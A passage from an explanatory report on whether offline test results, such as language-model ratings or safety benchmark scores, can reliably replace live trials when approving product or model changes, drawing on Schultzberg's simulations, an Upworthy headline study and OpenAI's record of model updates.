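Schultzberg also tried the method on 183 real comparisons of headlines from Upworthy, a news site. A language model rated how clearly each headline described what readers would get, and the outcome was how many people clicked. The ratings explained only about 2% of the variation in the effect on clicks. The rule would have required an improvement of 134 points on a 100-point scale, so every change would have gone to a live trial. Because clarity and clicks are different goals, this result shows that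 the rule can leave every change unapproved, but it is not a fair test of offline evaluation in general.

To apply the rule to safety, a developer would need a long history of comparable changes. In Schultzberg's simulations with a 5% limit on wrong releases, the rule exceeded the limit when it was based on one in five histories of 100 changes and 6% of histories of 400 changes. OpenAI's public record covers only three changes of model, and Challenging Prompts predicted the direction of the larger movements little better than guessing would. This evidence would not justify skipping a check on real use. Mixing unlike changes to get a longer history is dangerous, because two groups in which the test predicts nothing can show a strong relationship when combined.

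Even a rule with a good record can stop working. Once a company releases changes based on test results alone, it no longer sees the live outcomes that would reveal the problem. Schultzberg proposes still sending a random fraction of the approved changes to a live trial.
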